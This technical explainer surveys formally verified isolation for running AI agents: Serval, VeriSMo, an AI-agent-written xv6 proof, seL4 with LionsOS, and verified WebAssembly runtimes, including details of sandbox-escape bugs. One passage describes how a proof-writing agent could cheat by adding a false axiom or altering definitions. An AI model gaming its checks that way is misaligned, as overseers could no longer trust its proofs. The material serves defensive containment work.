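The group used Serval to re-verify two systems that other researchers had already proved correct. One was the single-core version of CertiKOS that has a security theorem. The other was Komodo, which protects areas of memory called *enclaves* from the operating system. Porting each system to RISC-V and verifying it took about four person-weeks, and the proofs now run in about 3 minutes for CertiKOS and 13 for Komodo. The original CertiKOS has roughly 200,000 lines of specification and proof, but comparing the two efforts overstates Serval's advantage,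 because the group could reuse existing designs and specifications. The new proofs cover the binary, including boot code and assembly, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Like Hyperkernel, both systems run on one core and have no unbounded loops.

The work also revealed a leak in how CertiKOS numbers processes. If each process can have up to 10 children, the children of process 2 get the numbers 21 to 30 in order, so child 24 can tell that its parent had already created three others. The original theorem permits this because it doesn't restrict what a parent reveals to a new child. Nickel's definition is stricter and rejects the scheme, so in the new version the parent chooses the child's number.

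Serval can also find bugs without a complete proof. Linux can load small programs into its kernel in a format called BPF and translate them into machine code, and a bug in the translator can compromise the whole system. Nelson and colleagues used Serval to check the translation one instruction at a time and found 15 bugs that Linux's extensive tests had missed. They found three more in Keystone, another enclave system, and the developers of both projects fixed all of them. The *Serval* page of UNSAT, the group's laboratory, lists a later tool called Jitterbug for writing and verifying such translators.

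### Verus: annotated Rust

Verus, which Amazon used for parts of the Nitro Isolation Engine, is less automatic than Serval but can verify code that has unbounded loops or runs on several cores. Engineers add preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to Rust code, and Z3 proves most of the steps between them. With the right loop invariant, the frame allocator's proof holds for a list of any length.

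In Verus, *tracked* proof variables, such as permissions to write to a page, obey Rust's ownership rules. Hyperkernel's developers also started in Rust but abandoned it, partly because those rules didn't suit a kernel with many entry points.

Zhou, Anjali and colleagues (2024) used Verus to verify VeriSMo, a security module for *confidential virtual machines*, whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the hypervisor can't read it. VeriSMo runs inside the virtual machine with more privilege than the guest operating system, manages encryption keys and checks which code may run. It treats the hypervisor as an attacker that can interrupt it and change the hardware's state at any moment.

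The team split the proof into two layers:

- The upper layer is a mathematical model of the hardware that includes the hypervisor's possible actions. The team proved that every step preserves the virtual machine's confidentiality and integrity, provided VeriSMo meets certain conditions whenever it uses the hardware.
- In the lower layer, Verus checks that the Rust code meets those conditions. Tracked permissions keep VeriSMo's own processors from interfering with one another.

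For example, VeriSMo might turn off encryption for a page, which is legitimate if the page is meant to be shared with the hypervisor. If VeriSMo later writes a secret to that page, the hypervisor can read the secret. The problem isn't visible in either line of code alone, so the proof has to consider both together.

Verifying VeriSMo takes about 6 minutes on a 32-core machine. While proving it, Zhou and colleagues found a subtle confidentiality requirement that AMD had overlooked in its own module, SVSM. SVSM is also written in Rust, so memory safety alone had not prevented the oversight. VeriSMo's proof assumes that a separately verified cryptographic library is correct, and VeriSMo can't stop the hypervisor from refusing to run the virtual machine.

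Atmosphere, from the University of Utah, applies Verus to a whole microkernel written in Rust.

### xv6: a proof written by AI agents

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, autumn 2026) reports a proof of xv6 itself, the kernel that Hyperkernel's developers had redesigned to avoid difficult loops and concurrency. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made only small changes to xv6 besides fixing bugs. Their RISC-V version has a file system, allows interrupts while the kernel is running and uses eight cores in the proof.

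The main theorem restricts what the system can print on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of errors, such as running out of memory. Proving this requires showing that the kernel handles page tables, interrupts and disk access correctly. The theorem also covers several other commands, as well as files that must survive a power cut. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base.

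The part most relevant to agents' code is xv6's sandbox, where a user can run any unverified program. The program can print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel or change any file that wasn't already open when it started.

Agents running in Claude Code wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, so the proof is about 240 times as long. That is roughly ten times seL4's ratio, partly because the proof follows each machine instruction through the hardware. The project took 102 days of elapsed time, including building its proof framework, MachCSL. That figure isn't directly comparable with seL4's person-years, and it excludes the cost of running the agents. If the two authors did all the human work, they spent little more than half a person-year on it.

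Kaashoek and Zeldovich still did a lot of that work themselves, planning the framework in detail and helping design the intermediate layers and specifications. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of the paper. They didn't need to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also found a bug in the official RISC-V model, which is worrying because the theorem assumes that model is correct.

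The theorem has other limits. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. The theorem doesn't cover noninterference, so a sandboxed program might learn another process's secrets. The memory model lets processors reorder reads but not writes, whereas the RISC-V standard allows both. xv6 is also a teaching kernel, thousands of times smaller than Linux.

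Each of these proofs lacks something that an operator might want:

| | Hyperkernel | NiStar | CertiKOS on Serval | VeriSMo | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the proof steps | Z3 | Z3 | Z3 | Z3, with annotations | Mostly AI agents |
| Unbounded loops | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Several cores | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers the binary | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Theorem about information leaks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

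### What people still have to check

A proof assistant checks every step, so an agent can make a thousand bad attempts without getting a false proof accepted. As long as the checker works, the author's skill and honesty don't affect whether an accepted proof is valid. Z3's answers normally don't get this kind of check.

An agent that couldn't prove a theorem could still cheat outside the proof steps by adding a false axiom or changing a definition until the theorem became easy. Rocq can list the axioms that a theorem uses, which makes an added axiom easy to spot. To catch a changed definition, someone has to read the theorem and every definition it depends on. For xv6, these definitions include the model of the processor, memory and devices.

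The reader can skip the specifications of the kernel's internal functions, because a mistake in one of them either makes the proof of the console theorem fail or doesn't affect that theorem. But a different property, such as secrecy, needs another theorem, which the reader has to read just as carefully.

Even experts can miss a mismatch between a specification and the code. The mCertiKOS specification treated loading a program as using no memory, but the code used part of the process's memory allowance. No proof failed, because the developers had left the loading code unverified. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues had to change the design in NiKOS before they could prove noninterference.

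Even comparing two specifications can be difficult. Komodo's original security definition would allow a call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros, though Komodo's functional specification rules out such a call. The definition used with Serval forbids it. Nelson and colleagues worked with three definitions of noninterference and had no simple answer to which bugs each one prevents. An AI agent could propose a fourth, but someone would still have to decide, for instance, whether a new process may have access to the number of its siblings.

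## How can ordinary Linux programs run on top of seL4?

Ordinary Linux programs run on seL4 inside a virtual machine that runs Linux. An agent's script relies on Python, a shell, a file system and a package manager, and seL4 has none of these. A Linux guest provides them all unchanged, and seL4 in hypervisor mode confines the guest to its allotted memory.

The guest also needs a VMM to emulate its devices. According to *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases* (de Matos and Ahvenjärvi, 2022), the VMM on seL4 is an ordinary user program, and each guest commonly has its own. Each Firecracker process also runs at user level and serves one guest, but the kernel beneath it is Linux.

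### A page fault

Most page faults in a guest never reach seL4. If Python touches a page that Linux hasn't loaded yet, the guest's kernel updates its own page table and carries on. seL4 gets involved only when the stage-two table has no entry for the address. The addresses of virtual devices have no entries there, so that every access to them causes a fault. Suppose guest A's network driver reads the status register of its virtual network card. On the verified 64-bit Arm configuration, this happens:

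1. The processor switches to privilege level 2, and seL4's assembly code saves A's registers. The proofs assume that this works.
2. seL4's C code sends a message with the address to A's VMM. This step is proved.
3. The VMM recognises the address and works out what a real card would return. Nobody has proved this code correct.
4. The VMM asks seL4 to put the answer in A's register and resume A. seL4 checks that the VMM has a capability to A's thread. This is proved too.
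5. The assembly code restores A's registers, which the proofs again assume.

If the VMM makes a mistake at step 3, A's driver gets a wrong answer. Other guests don't notice.

### A network packet

Now suppose that the script installs a package and Linux has a request to send. Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*, describe how packets travel in LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. It splits the work between small programs in separate address spaces. A *driver* handles one particular card, and *virtualisers* share the card between clients. For a Linux guest, the client is its VMM:

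| Step for an outgoing packet | Carried out by | Status on 64-bit Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Put the packet in a VirtIO queue and write to a device register | Guest's Linux | Needs no proof, since the theorems allow any guest |
| Turn the resulting fault into a message | seL4 | C code proved, assembly assumed |
| Move the packet to an outgoing buffer | VMM | Unproved |
| Signal the transmit virtualiser | seL4 | Proved |
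| Choose the next packet and convert its position into an address for the card | Transmit virtualiser | Unproved |
| Write that address into the card's own queue | Driver | Unproved |
| Read the packet by DMA | Network card | Assumed to behave |

The driver handles only the packet's address. LionsOS doesn't map the data into the driver's memory, so the driver can't read the packet directly.

Incoming packets are harder to keep apart because the network card puts each one in the next free buffer, regardless of which guest it is for. A receive virtualiser reads the header and picks the recipient. LionsOS can then let every guest read the shared buffers, which is fast but lets each guest see the others' traffic, or it can use a *copier* for each guest to copy the data into that guest's own memory. Agents that don't trust each other need the copier or something equivalent. The copier also keeps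 the network available to other guests, because a guest that holds on to its packets can't use up the shared buffers.

### What contains a faulty VMM?

An attacker who controls guest A may also take over its VMM by exploiting a bug in it. The attacker then gains whatever the VMM's capabilities allow, which should be A's memory, A's virtual processor and a few channels. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that a VMM with no capability to guest B's memory can't change that memory.

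This is why Heiser and colleagues leave the VMM out of the trusted code in their demonstration system, a point-of-sale terminal. Besides seL4, they count about 3,100 lines of trusted LionsOS code and 66,000 lines of untrusted libraries, which can't break isolation. The VMM accounts for about 3,100 of the untrusted lines.

Shared components weaken this protection. Every guest on the machine uses the same virtualisers, and a faulty one could deliver one guest's packets to another. The driver is a more serious risk because it controls the network card's DMA.

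Giving a guest direct control of a device, known as *passthrough*, creates the same problem, but the program controlling the device is much larger. LionsOS uses passthrough to reuse Linux drivers. It runs the driver and a minimal Linux in a *driver VM*, so developers don't have to write a new driver for every sound card. If the device can use DMA, that entire Linux kernel becomes part of the trusted computing base unless the IOMMU restricts the device correctly. The seL4 proofs don't cover that restriction. Trustworthy Systems was still working on a "clean model" for IOMMU support in September 2026.

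A wrong capability layout can break the isolation without any bug in seL4, for instance by giving A's VMM a frame from B's memory. Extra authority can also let a program trigger faults that it otherwise couldn't. Neutrality, which is building a cloud platform on seL4, reported the x86 crash that version 14.0.0 fixed. To trigger it, a program needed untyped memory and the authority to manage capability slots. According to the seL4 Foundation, many systems that create programs at runtime give both to a management component.

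### Building the system from a description

Developers rarely create capabilities by hand. CAmkES, the older of the two main frameworks, generates a system from a description of its components and connections, and the CAmkES VM adds a VMM component for running guests. In 2022, de Matos and Ahvenjärvi found the VMM code badly fragmented. Companies kept modified copies for their own products, and these diverged from the shared version. As a result, fixes to the shared version may never reach the copies.

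Microkit is simpler, and LionsOS is built on it. A developer writes a file that lists *protection domains* (single-threaded programs with their own memory), the memory regions they share and the channels between them. Microkit's tools turn the file into the seL4 calls that set these up at start-up. For the agent example, the file would list a VMM for A, another for B, the network driver and the virtualisers, but no channel or shared memory between the two VMMs. Researchers have verified part of Microkit with SMT solvers. The LionsOS team also used SPIN, a model checker, to show that models of its components can't deadlock while signalling each other. This check covered only the models, so the C code may still contain errors.

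The verified initialiser starts from a capDL description, which lists every kernel object and the contents of every capability slot. It creates the objects from untyped memory, maps the frames, fills the slots and starts the threads. According to *seL4 L4.verified*, the overview of the proof repository, the proof shows that the initialiser's *specification* leads to correctly initialised systems. A reviewer still has to check that the program matches the specification and that the description matches what the operator intended. The seL4 Foundation lists this proof for only one configuration, which has hypervisor mode switched off and so can't run Linux as a hardware-virtualised guest.

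### Registers that outlive a context switch

By late August 2026, seL4 had proofs of both integrity and confidentiality on 64-bit Arm with hypervisor mode. A guest's kernel uses registers that ordinary programs can't access, such as the one that holds the address of its page tables. seL4 keeps their values in an object called a *virtual CPU* (VCPU). When the processor switches from guest A to A's VMM, seL4 can leave A's values in the hardware registers and save them only if another guest needs the registers. This speeds up the frequent switches between guest and VMM, but it also means that A's VCPU is partly in memory and partly in the processor after A stops running.

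This complicates the security proofs. If guest B belongs to another scheduling domain and runs next, seL4 would have to save A's registers during B's turn, so a step on behalf of B would change an object that belongs to A. B might also learn something from the delay. *FPU Context Switching* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2024) describes such a leak in seL4's handling of floating-point registers. The first program to run in B's domain could find out whether A's domain had used floating point, because the kernel had old values to save only if it had.

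They proposed that the kernel save these registers every time it leaves a domain. The proof can then rely on the invariant that any values still in the registers belong to a thread in the current domain. Version 14.0.0 of seL4, released in November 2025, saves both floating-point and VCPU state on every domain switch. Values may still remain in the registers after a switch between threads in the same domain, but the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover leaks between those threads.

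Ryan Barry of Proofcraft spoke about the proofs at the seL4 Summit in September 2026. In the abstract, Barry (2026) says that VCPUs and floating-point state needed new proof techniques but doesn't describe them. The change in version 14.0.0 presumably helped.

seL4's proofs still assume that the low-level switching code is correct, and that code caused the leak between Arm guests that release 16.0.0 fixed. Another fault, fixed in version 14.0.0, could make the kernel save a guest's floating-point permission twice, the second time after changing it for another program. The guest could then use floating point even when its own settings disallowed it.

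Virtualisation on x86 servers remains unproved, but development has continued. The programme of the 2026 summit included a live demonstration of LionsOS booting Windows on x86.

### The helicopter experiments

Professional attackers tested a Linux guest on seL4 in HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017, according to Heiser (2025). One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. By the participants' own accounts, engineers moved its mission computer to seL4 and put the camera software in a separate Linux virtual machine. The attackers then got six weeks and administrator access inside that virtual machine, roughly what an isolation layer for agents has to assume. They could disrupt the virtual machine but couldn't escape it or affect the rest of the aircraft. In February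 2017 the helicopter, with a safety pilot on board, kept flying safely while compromised camera software attacked the mission computer.

The experiment is encouraging, but one team's failure over six weeks is much weaker evidence than a theorem about every guest. seL4's isolation proofs did not provide such a theorem, since they still excluded virtualisation in 2021. The helicopter also had a fixed set of programs whose connections the engineers had planned in advance, whereas an agent platform has to start and stop guests all day.

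### What it costs

An operating system split into small programs has to switch between them constantly, and seL4 does this quickly. Heiser (2024) cites a 2019 measurement in which a round-trip message between two programs took 986 processor cycles on a 64-bit Intel chip, or about a third of a microsecond at 3 GHz. The hardware alone accounts for 790 of those cycles. Two other microkernels, Fiasco.OC and Google's Zircon, took 2,717 and 8,157 cycles.

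Heiser and colleagues, who develop LionsOS, compared its networking with that of Linux on an Arm board by sending packets to a program that returned them immediately. With everything on one core, LionsOS filled the 1 Gb/s connection and left about a third of the core idle, while Linux used the whole core and reached only about 500 Mb/s. The program in the LionsOS test was written for that system. A Linux guest would add its own network code, and many of its packets would pass through the VMM, so the result doesn't show that agents in Linux guests would run faster than on plain Linux.

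Memory use depends on how much of Linux the guest needs. A driver VM with the default configuration took 70 MiB, and careful trimming reduced a storage driver VM to 12 MiB. A guest with Python and a package manager would need considerably more.

When several cores share one seL4 kernel, the lock around it also adds overhead. Work presented at the 2026 summit found that this overhead can be around 50% for critical kernel operations.

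### Carrels and Atoll

LionsOS targets embedded devices, whose designers know in advance which programs will run. Two projects are trying to bring seL4 to servers.

Trustworthy Systems' *Carrels* describes a research prototype for short-lived services, which the group began in April 2025 with money from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The system starts with a fixed number of empty *proto-containers*. A proto-container becomes a container when a program is loaded into it, and becomes empty again when the program ends. Each program carries a signed list of the outside services it may use. A library linked into the program handles files and networking, so most containers need no Linux.

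A container could run the sales script from the first section only if the script works in MicroPython, a small version of Python that lacks many common packages. For everything else, Carrels can run a stripped-down Linux in a virtual machine, which starts more slowly because Linux has to boot. The project aims to match Linux containers in start-up time and speed. Zhu (2026) promised to present preliminary results showing low overhead in a talk on 3 September. *MettEagle* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It found that containers on a different microkernel, L4Re, performed about as well as on Linux and sometimes started faster.

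Atoll is Neutrality's planned cloud platform, which would run different customers' workloads on the same ordinary servers. The seL4 Foundation writes that Atoll "provides a mathematical proof of isolation between customer workloads", but in the same announcement it says that Neutrality "is building" the platform and will extend seL4's proofs and hardware support. The proof for customer workloads is therefore best treated as a goal.

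Neutrality fixed the VCPU crash in seL4 and, at the 2026 summit, proposed a new way to start the kernel. On Arm, seL4 currently fixes its map of physical memory at compile time, but an Arm server provides the map only when it boots. Neutrality wants a separate program to read the map and specify which resources the kernel should use. This would make seL4 easier to run on servers and give the proofs a clearer description of the kernel's starting state.

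No agent product that runs on seL4 appears in the seL4 Foundation's news or its 2026 summit programme, and there may not be one yet. The AI agents in the summit programme were tools for building seL4 systems. In one project, HAMR, agents write models, code and contracts for seL4 components, and people review the work at set points.

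## What do verified WebAssembly runtimes guarantee?

Verified WebAssembly runtimes guarantee that a guest program can't access memory outside its own region. One also guarantees that the guest can't use files or network addresses its host hasn't allowed. Each proof covers one part of a runtime, such as the compiler or the code that handles file calls, and no widely used runtime has proofs for all its parts.

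WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a small instruction set originally designed for web browsers. Compilers for C, Rust, Go and many other languages can produce it. A *runtime* usually translates a Wasm program into machine code and runs it inside the host application's process, so the program doesn't need a virtual machine or its own copy of Linux.

### How Wasm confines a program

The guest and the host application share the same page tables and privilege level, so the processor would let the guest's machine code read the host's memory. The compiler has to prevent this by adding checks, a technique called *software fault isolation*. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno (2022), in *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly*, describe the features of Wasm that make this manageable:

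- Typed instructions: before running a program, the runtime checks that every instruction will receive operands of the right type.
- Linear memory: the program keeps its data in one array of bytes. A load gives a position in that array, so the program never handles a machine address.
- Structured control flow: a jump can only go to a block or loop that encloses it. A call through a function pointer uses an index into a table, and the runtime checks the index and the function's type.
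- Imports: Wasm has no system calls. A program can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies. Many hosts supply the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), which includes calls for files and the network.

Wasm has fewer than 200 instructions, while x86-64 has between 1,500 and 6,000, depending on how one counts.

### One memory load

Suppose a C program keeps sales figures in a record, with the total 72 bytes from the start:

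```c
int get_total(struct sales *s) { return s->total; }
```

In Wasm, the body of this function takes two instructions:

```text
local.get 0           ;; push the position s
i32.load offset=72    ;; pop it and push the 4 bytes at s + 72
```

On x86-64, a compiler can turn them into two machine instructions. Here `rax` holds s, and `rdi` holds the address where linear memory starts:

```text
mov eax, eax                ; keep the low 32 bits of rax, clear the rest
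mov eax, [rdi + rax + 72]   ; load the total
```

The first instruction guarantees that `rax` is below 2^32, or 4 GB. The constant offset in a load must also be below 4 GB, so the load starts less than 8 GB above `rdi`. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"; Johnson, Thien and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Lucet compiler uses this limit. Lucet reserves 8 GB for each guest and makes the upper half a *guard region*, where any access causes a page fault. If a load goes past the first 4 GB, it falls in the guard region and the runtime stops the guest.

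The compiler can also check the bounds explicitly, which is how it has to handle Wasm's newer 64-bit memories, since no guard region could be large enough for every 64-bit position. For the 32-bit example, the check looks like this:

```text
mov eax, eax
lea rcx, [rax + 76]         ; where the 4 bytes end
cmp rcx, size
ja  stop                    ; past the end of memory
mov eax, [rdi + rax + 72]
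```

In either version, one missing or wrong instruction can expose the host's memory. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, unless someone proves it correct or checks its output.

### Proofs about the language

Conrad Watt published a machine-checked model of Wasm in Isabelle in 2018. Its successor, WasmCert, has versions in Isabelle/HOL and Rocq. The main theorem is *type soundness*:

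> If a program passes the type check, then after any number of steps it has finished, has stopped with an error that Wasm defines, or can take another step.

A program that passes the check therefore never reaches a state for which the language has no rule, such as an addition with only one operand. *CT-Wasm* (2018), which extended Watt's model with types for secret data, gives the original model's length as about 8,600 lines of Isabelle. The theorem is about the language, so it would hold even if a runtime compiled every memory load incorrectly.

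WasmRef-Isabelle, an interpreter cited in the review *WebAssembly and Security* (2024), is proven to follow the Isabelle model. The developers of Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, adopted it as a *test oracle*. A fuzzer generates a random program and runs it on both Wasmtime and the interpreter. If the results differ, Wasmtime is probably wrong. The interpreter is too slow for production but works well as an oracle, although this method tests Wasmtime only on the programs the fuzzer generates.

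Researchers have also built tools for proving properties of particular guest programs, although an isolation layer has to work even for guests that nobody has analysed. In *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly*, Watt, Maksimović and colleagues (2018) verified a small library for storing sorted data. *Wanilla* (2025) presents an automatic analysis that checks whether a Wasm program leaks secret inputs. It considers only runs that finish normally, so a program it accepts could still reveal a secret by crashing or looping forever.

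### vWasm and rWasm

Bosamiya and colleagues built two compilers that guarantee confinement. In the first, vWasm, an unverified front end translates Wasm into a simpler form, a verified sandboxing step makes every memory access safe, and a trusted printer writes the x86-64 assembly. Where possible, the sandboxing step clears the upper bits of an address instead of checking that it is in bounds. For example, if the guest's region has 65,536 bytes, keeping the low 16 bits turns address 0x12345 into 0x2345.

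The theorem, checked by the proof tool F\*, says in simplified form:

If the sandboxing step turns a program c into c′ and the starting state is valid, then c′ never accesses memory outside the sandbox, no matter how many steps it runs.

Because c can be any program, a mistake in the front end can't break the guarantee. But the theorem doesn't establish that c′ computes what the guest's author intended. Random testing found more than 15 mistakes in vWasm that could produce wrong results, none of which threatened the sandbox. Changing 0x12345 to 0x2345 also departs from the Wasm standard, which requires the program to stop. With vWasm, the program may instead continue and corrupt its own data.

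The second compiler, rWasm, translates Wasm into Rust without any `unsafe` code and lets the ordinary Rust compiler do the rest. Rust's memory safety then confines the guest, with no new proof:

| | vWasm | rWasm |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the guarantee | Machine-checked proof about the assembly code | Rust's memory safety |
| Main trusted parts | F\*, Z3, OCaml, processor model, printer, assembler | Rust compiler |
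| Development effort | About 2 person-years | About 1 person-month |
| Speed of compiled programs | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than with other compilers | 3% to 26% slower than with three of the four fastest runtimes |
| Average compilation time | 16 seconds | 137 seconds |

Nearly all the slowdown in vWasm's output comes from its simple front end, not from the proof. Switching off the sandboxing step changed run times by only 0.2%. Developers could improve the front end without changing the proof.

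Waiting 137 seconds for each new script would be impractical for an agent. If the agent writes Python, the operator can avoid this wait by compiling a Python interpreter to Wasm once and giving it each script as data. The guarantee still holds because the guest is the interpreter together with whatever script it runs.

### Checking Cranelift's rules

Wasmtime comes from the Bytecode Alliance, a group of companies and other organisations that develop Wasm software. Its default compiler is Cranelift. According to *CLIR* (2026), a paper on testing Cranelift, the compiler works with a general intermediate code and then *lowers* it, which means choosing machine instructions for a particular processor. Developers write the lowering rules in a special language, ISLE, with separate rules for each type of processor.

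One wrong rule caused a fault with a severity of 9.9 out of 10, which Wasmtime's developers fixed in 2023. An x86-64 load can multiply part of its address by 8, so Cranelift used this feature when a Wasm program shifted a position x left by three bits before a load. But the Wasm shift keeps only 32 bits of the result, while the processor's address calculation keeps 64. If x is 0x60000000, the two give different positions:

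- Wasm: 8x is 0x300000000, and its low 32 bits are 0.
- Processor: the load goes to 0x300000000, which is 12 GB above the start of linear memory.

The second address is beyond the guard region and could belong to another guest. An SMT solver can find such a case by searching for a 32-bit x that satisfies

(8x mod 2^32) ≠ 8x.

The verification tool Crocus automates this search. Engineers first have to annotate each term in a rule with its meaning (Bytecode Alliance, *Crocus*). In *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (2024), VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues applied Crocus to the rules for Wasm 1.0's integer operations on AArch64 (64-bit Arm). They also reproduced three known bugs, including the one above, and found two new ones.

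Its successor, Arrival, reasons about chains of rules, so engineers have to write fewer annotations. It also covers rules that involve memory or can stop the program. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents Arrival as a way to handle the complexity of an industrial compiler. According to the *Artifact Evaluation* published with the paper, Arrival verifies nearly all the AArch64 rules that a Wasm program can reach.

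Besides choosing instructions, Cranelift optimises the intermediate code, assigns values to registers and encodes the result as bytes. Cranelift's website describes a checker for register assignment that developers use during fuzzing, but it doesn't check every program that a user compiles.

### Checking the compiled program

VeriWasm, the tool presented by Johnson, Thien and colleagues, checks the finished machine code. Unlike seL4's translation validation, it doesn't compare the code with its source. It only has to establish that the code stays inside its sandbox. For the two-instruction load above, it works like this:

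1. At the start of the function, VeriWasm assumes that `rdi` holds the start of linear memory and treats `rax` as unknown.
2. After `mov eax, eax`, it marks `rax` as bounded, meaning below 2^32.
3. At the load, it checks that one part of the address is the start of linear memory and that the other parts are bounded.
4. Before any call to another function, it checks that `rdi` still holds the start of linear memory. This justifies the assumption in step 1 for the function being called.

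Without the first instruction, `rax` would still be unknown at step 3 and VeriWasm would reject the program. Similar rules cover the stack, global variables and jumps. A proof in Rocq shows that no program the analysis accepts can break isolation. An early version of the tool lacked the check in step 4, and the researchers noticed only when they tried to prove the analysis correct.

VeriWasm caught all 11 known bugs in a test set drawn from Lucet and older sandboxes. It also accepted all 119 ordinary modules tested, including 103 that customers were running at Fastly, a web content delivery company. The median check took less than two seconds, but one Fastly module took three minutes.

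Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm failed to detect CVE-2021-32629, a sandbox escape bug in both Lucet and Wasmtime, because its specification handled signed numbers incorrectly. The Rocq proof was valid, but for a specification that didn't match the processor. VeriWasm's machine-code decoder is also unverified. The tool accepts only x86-64 code from Lucet, which the Bytecode Alliance has since abandoned in favour of Wasmtime.

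### File and network calls

A guest can also escape by getting the runtime to act on its behalf. *WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the runtime Wasmer. When a guest asked to delete a directory, Wasmer checked the path and produced a safe version, but then passed the original path to the operating system. A guest could therefore delete directories outside its own folder. Eight other calls handled paths correctly.

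WaVe is a runtime that implements WASI's 45 calls, with a proof that they enforce three rules:

- Memory: every access that the runtime or the operating system makes for the guest stays inside the guest's linear memory.
- Files: every path stays inside the folder assigned to the guest.
- Network: the guest can connect only to addresses on a list that it can't change.

The developers described each system call by its possible effects, such as "writes this many bytes here" or "opens this path". Prusti, a verifier for Rust, checks that every effect obeys the rules, whatever arguments the guest supplies. For files, WaVe replaces each symbolic link with the location it points to. It then goes through the path one part at a time, keeping a count that rises by one for each folder and falls by one for each `..`. The count for `./foo/../..` ends at −1, which means the path leads outside the guest's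 folder, so WaVe rejects it. The same proof would have failed on Wasmer's code because nothing guaranteed that the original path was safe.

WaVe has 7,264 lines of code, 1,357 of them trusted. The rules take up only 43 lines, so a reviewer can read them in a few minutes. In tests with seven applications, WaVe spent less time on WASI calls than Wasmtime did.

WaVe's proof assumes that the operating system works correctly, that each guest has only one thread and that nothing else uses the guest's folder. A coding agent could easily violate the last assumption by sharing a project folder with the user's editor. If another program replaced a directory with a symbolic link after WaVe checked the path, the guest might reach a file outside the folder.

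### How much of Wasmtime do these proofs cover?

| Part of the path | Closest proof | Does it apply to Wasmtime? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Wasm language | WasmCert | It covers the language, not Wasmtime's code |
| Making memory accesses safe | vWasm | No, it covers a different compiler |
| Choosing machine instructions | Crocus, Arrival | Yes, for nearly all relevant AArch64 rules in the version checked |
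| Finished machine code | VeriWasm | No, it accepts only Lucet's output |
| File and network calls | WaVe | No, it covers a different runtime |

Johnson, Laufer and colleagues suggest combining WaVe with VeriWasm and running both on a verified operating system such as seL4. That would cover most of the path, but the parts don't yet work together. The team tested WaVe with the wasm2c compiler, whose output VeriWasm can't check.

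### Wasmtime's security advisories

The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) announced 12 advisories at once, three times as many as in all of 2025. The four from 2025 were much less serious, and none concerned a compiler. Two covered crashes, one covered a memory leak, and one covered an unsafe way for the host to access shared memory.

Wasmtime's developers found 11 of the 12 faults with language models. They built a system in which several agents searched the code and then tried to confirm each suspected fault with a working exploit or test. Those 11 fall into these classes:

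| Where the faults were | Number | Worst effect | Relevant proof for Wasmtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, a simpler and newer compiler | 4 | Guest escapes the sandbox | None |
| Cranelift | 2 | Guest escapes the sandbox on AArch64 | Lowering rules, for the AArch64 fault |
| Component Model, which connects Wasm modules and passes data between them | 4 | Access to memory out of bounds | None |
| Allocator that reuses memory for new guests | 1 | Guest sees another guest's data | None |

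The Cranelift escape was possible even though researchers had already verified the lowering rules. Version 32.0.0 introduced the fault, but nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the developers updated it, the verifier found the same fault that the language model had found.

According to JuliaLang's copy of the Wasmtime advisory, the compiled code could calculate the same address in two ways. It checked the bounds of one result but loaded from the other, so a guest could pass the check with an in-bounds address and then access the host's memory.

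In the same announcement, the Bytecode Alliance says that Cranelift "has been formally verified". That claim is too broad because the proofs cover only the compiler's lowering rules. In a January developers' discussion (Bytecode Alliance, 2026), Cranelift developer Chris Fallin wrote that the researchers wanted to add Arrival to the main project "soon-ish". After the April faults, the developers decided to speed up that work so that every change to a lowering rule would have to pass verification.

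Most operators were probably not exposed to either escape. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) notes that the Winch fault affects only users who select that compiler. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Wasmtime* (2026), the Cranelift fault requires 64-bit memory and a non-default setting that turns off one of two protections. Cranelift on x86-64, which production systems have used most, had neither escape, but it had milder faults in January and April that could make it load data from outside the sandbox. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-24116* (2026), the guest couldn't see the data loaded through the January fault unless Cranelift had another bug.

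The developers found no new security faults in the final week of their three-week search. This suggests that they had found most of what these models could find in the code they searched, though a better model might find more. They also found that their earlier testing had not included continuous fuzzing on AArch64, and that no fuzzer had tried passing invalid strings between components, a test that could have exposed three of the Component Model faults.

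### What agents gain and lose

Once a runtime has compiled a Wasm program, it can start a new instance in microseconds, much faster than a microVM starts. An agent platform can therefore run every tool call in a new instance. Each instance also has a small interface to the host. A tool that only does calculations may need no imports, in which case it has no way to open a file or contact a server.

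Microsoft's Wassette, released in 2025, runs agents' tools as Wasm components on Wasmtime. Hugging Face's agent library smolagents can run generated Python in Pyodide, a Python interpreter compiled to Wasm. It runs Pyodide in Deno, which uses Google's V8 engine, so the proofs about Cranelift don't apply. If the Wasm runtime is inside a Hyperlight virtual machine, code that escapes the Wasm sandbox still has to get past the hypervisor.

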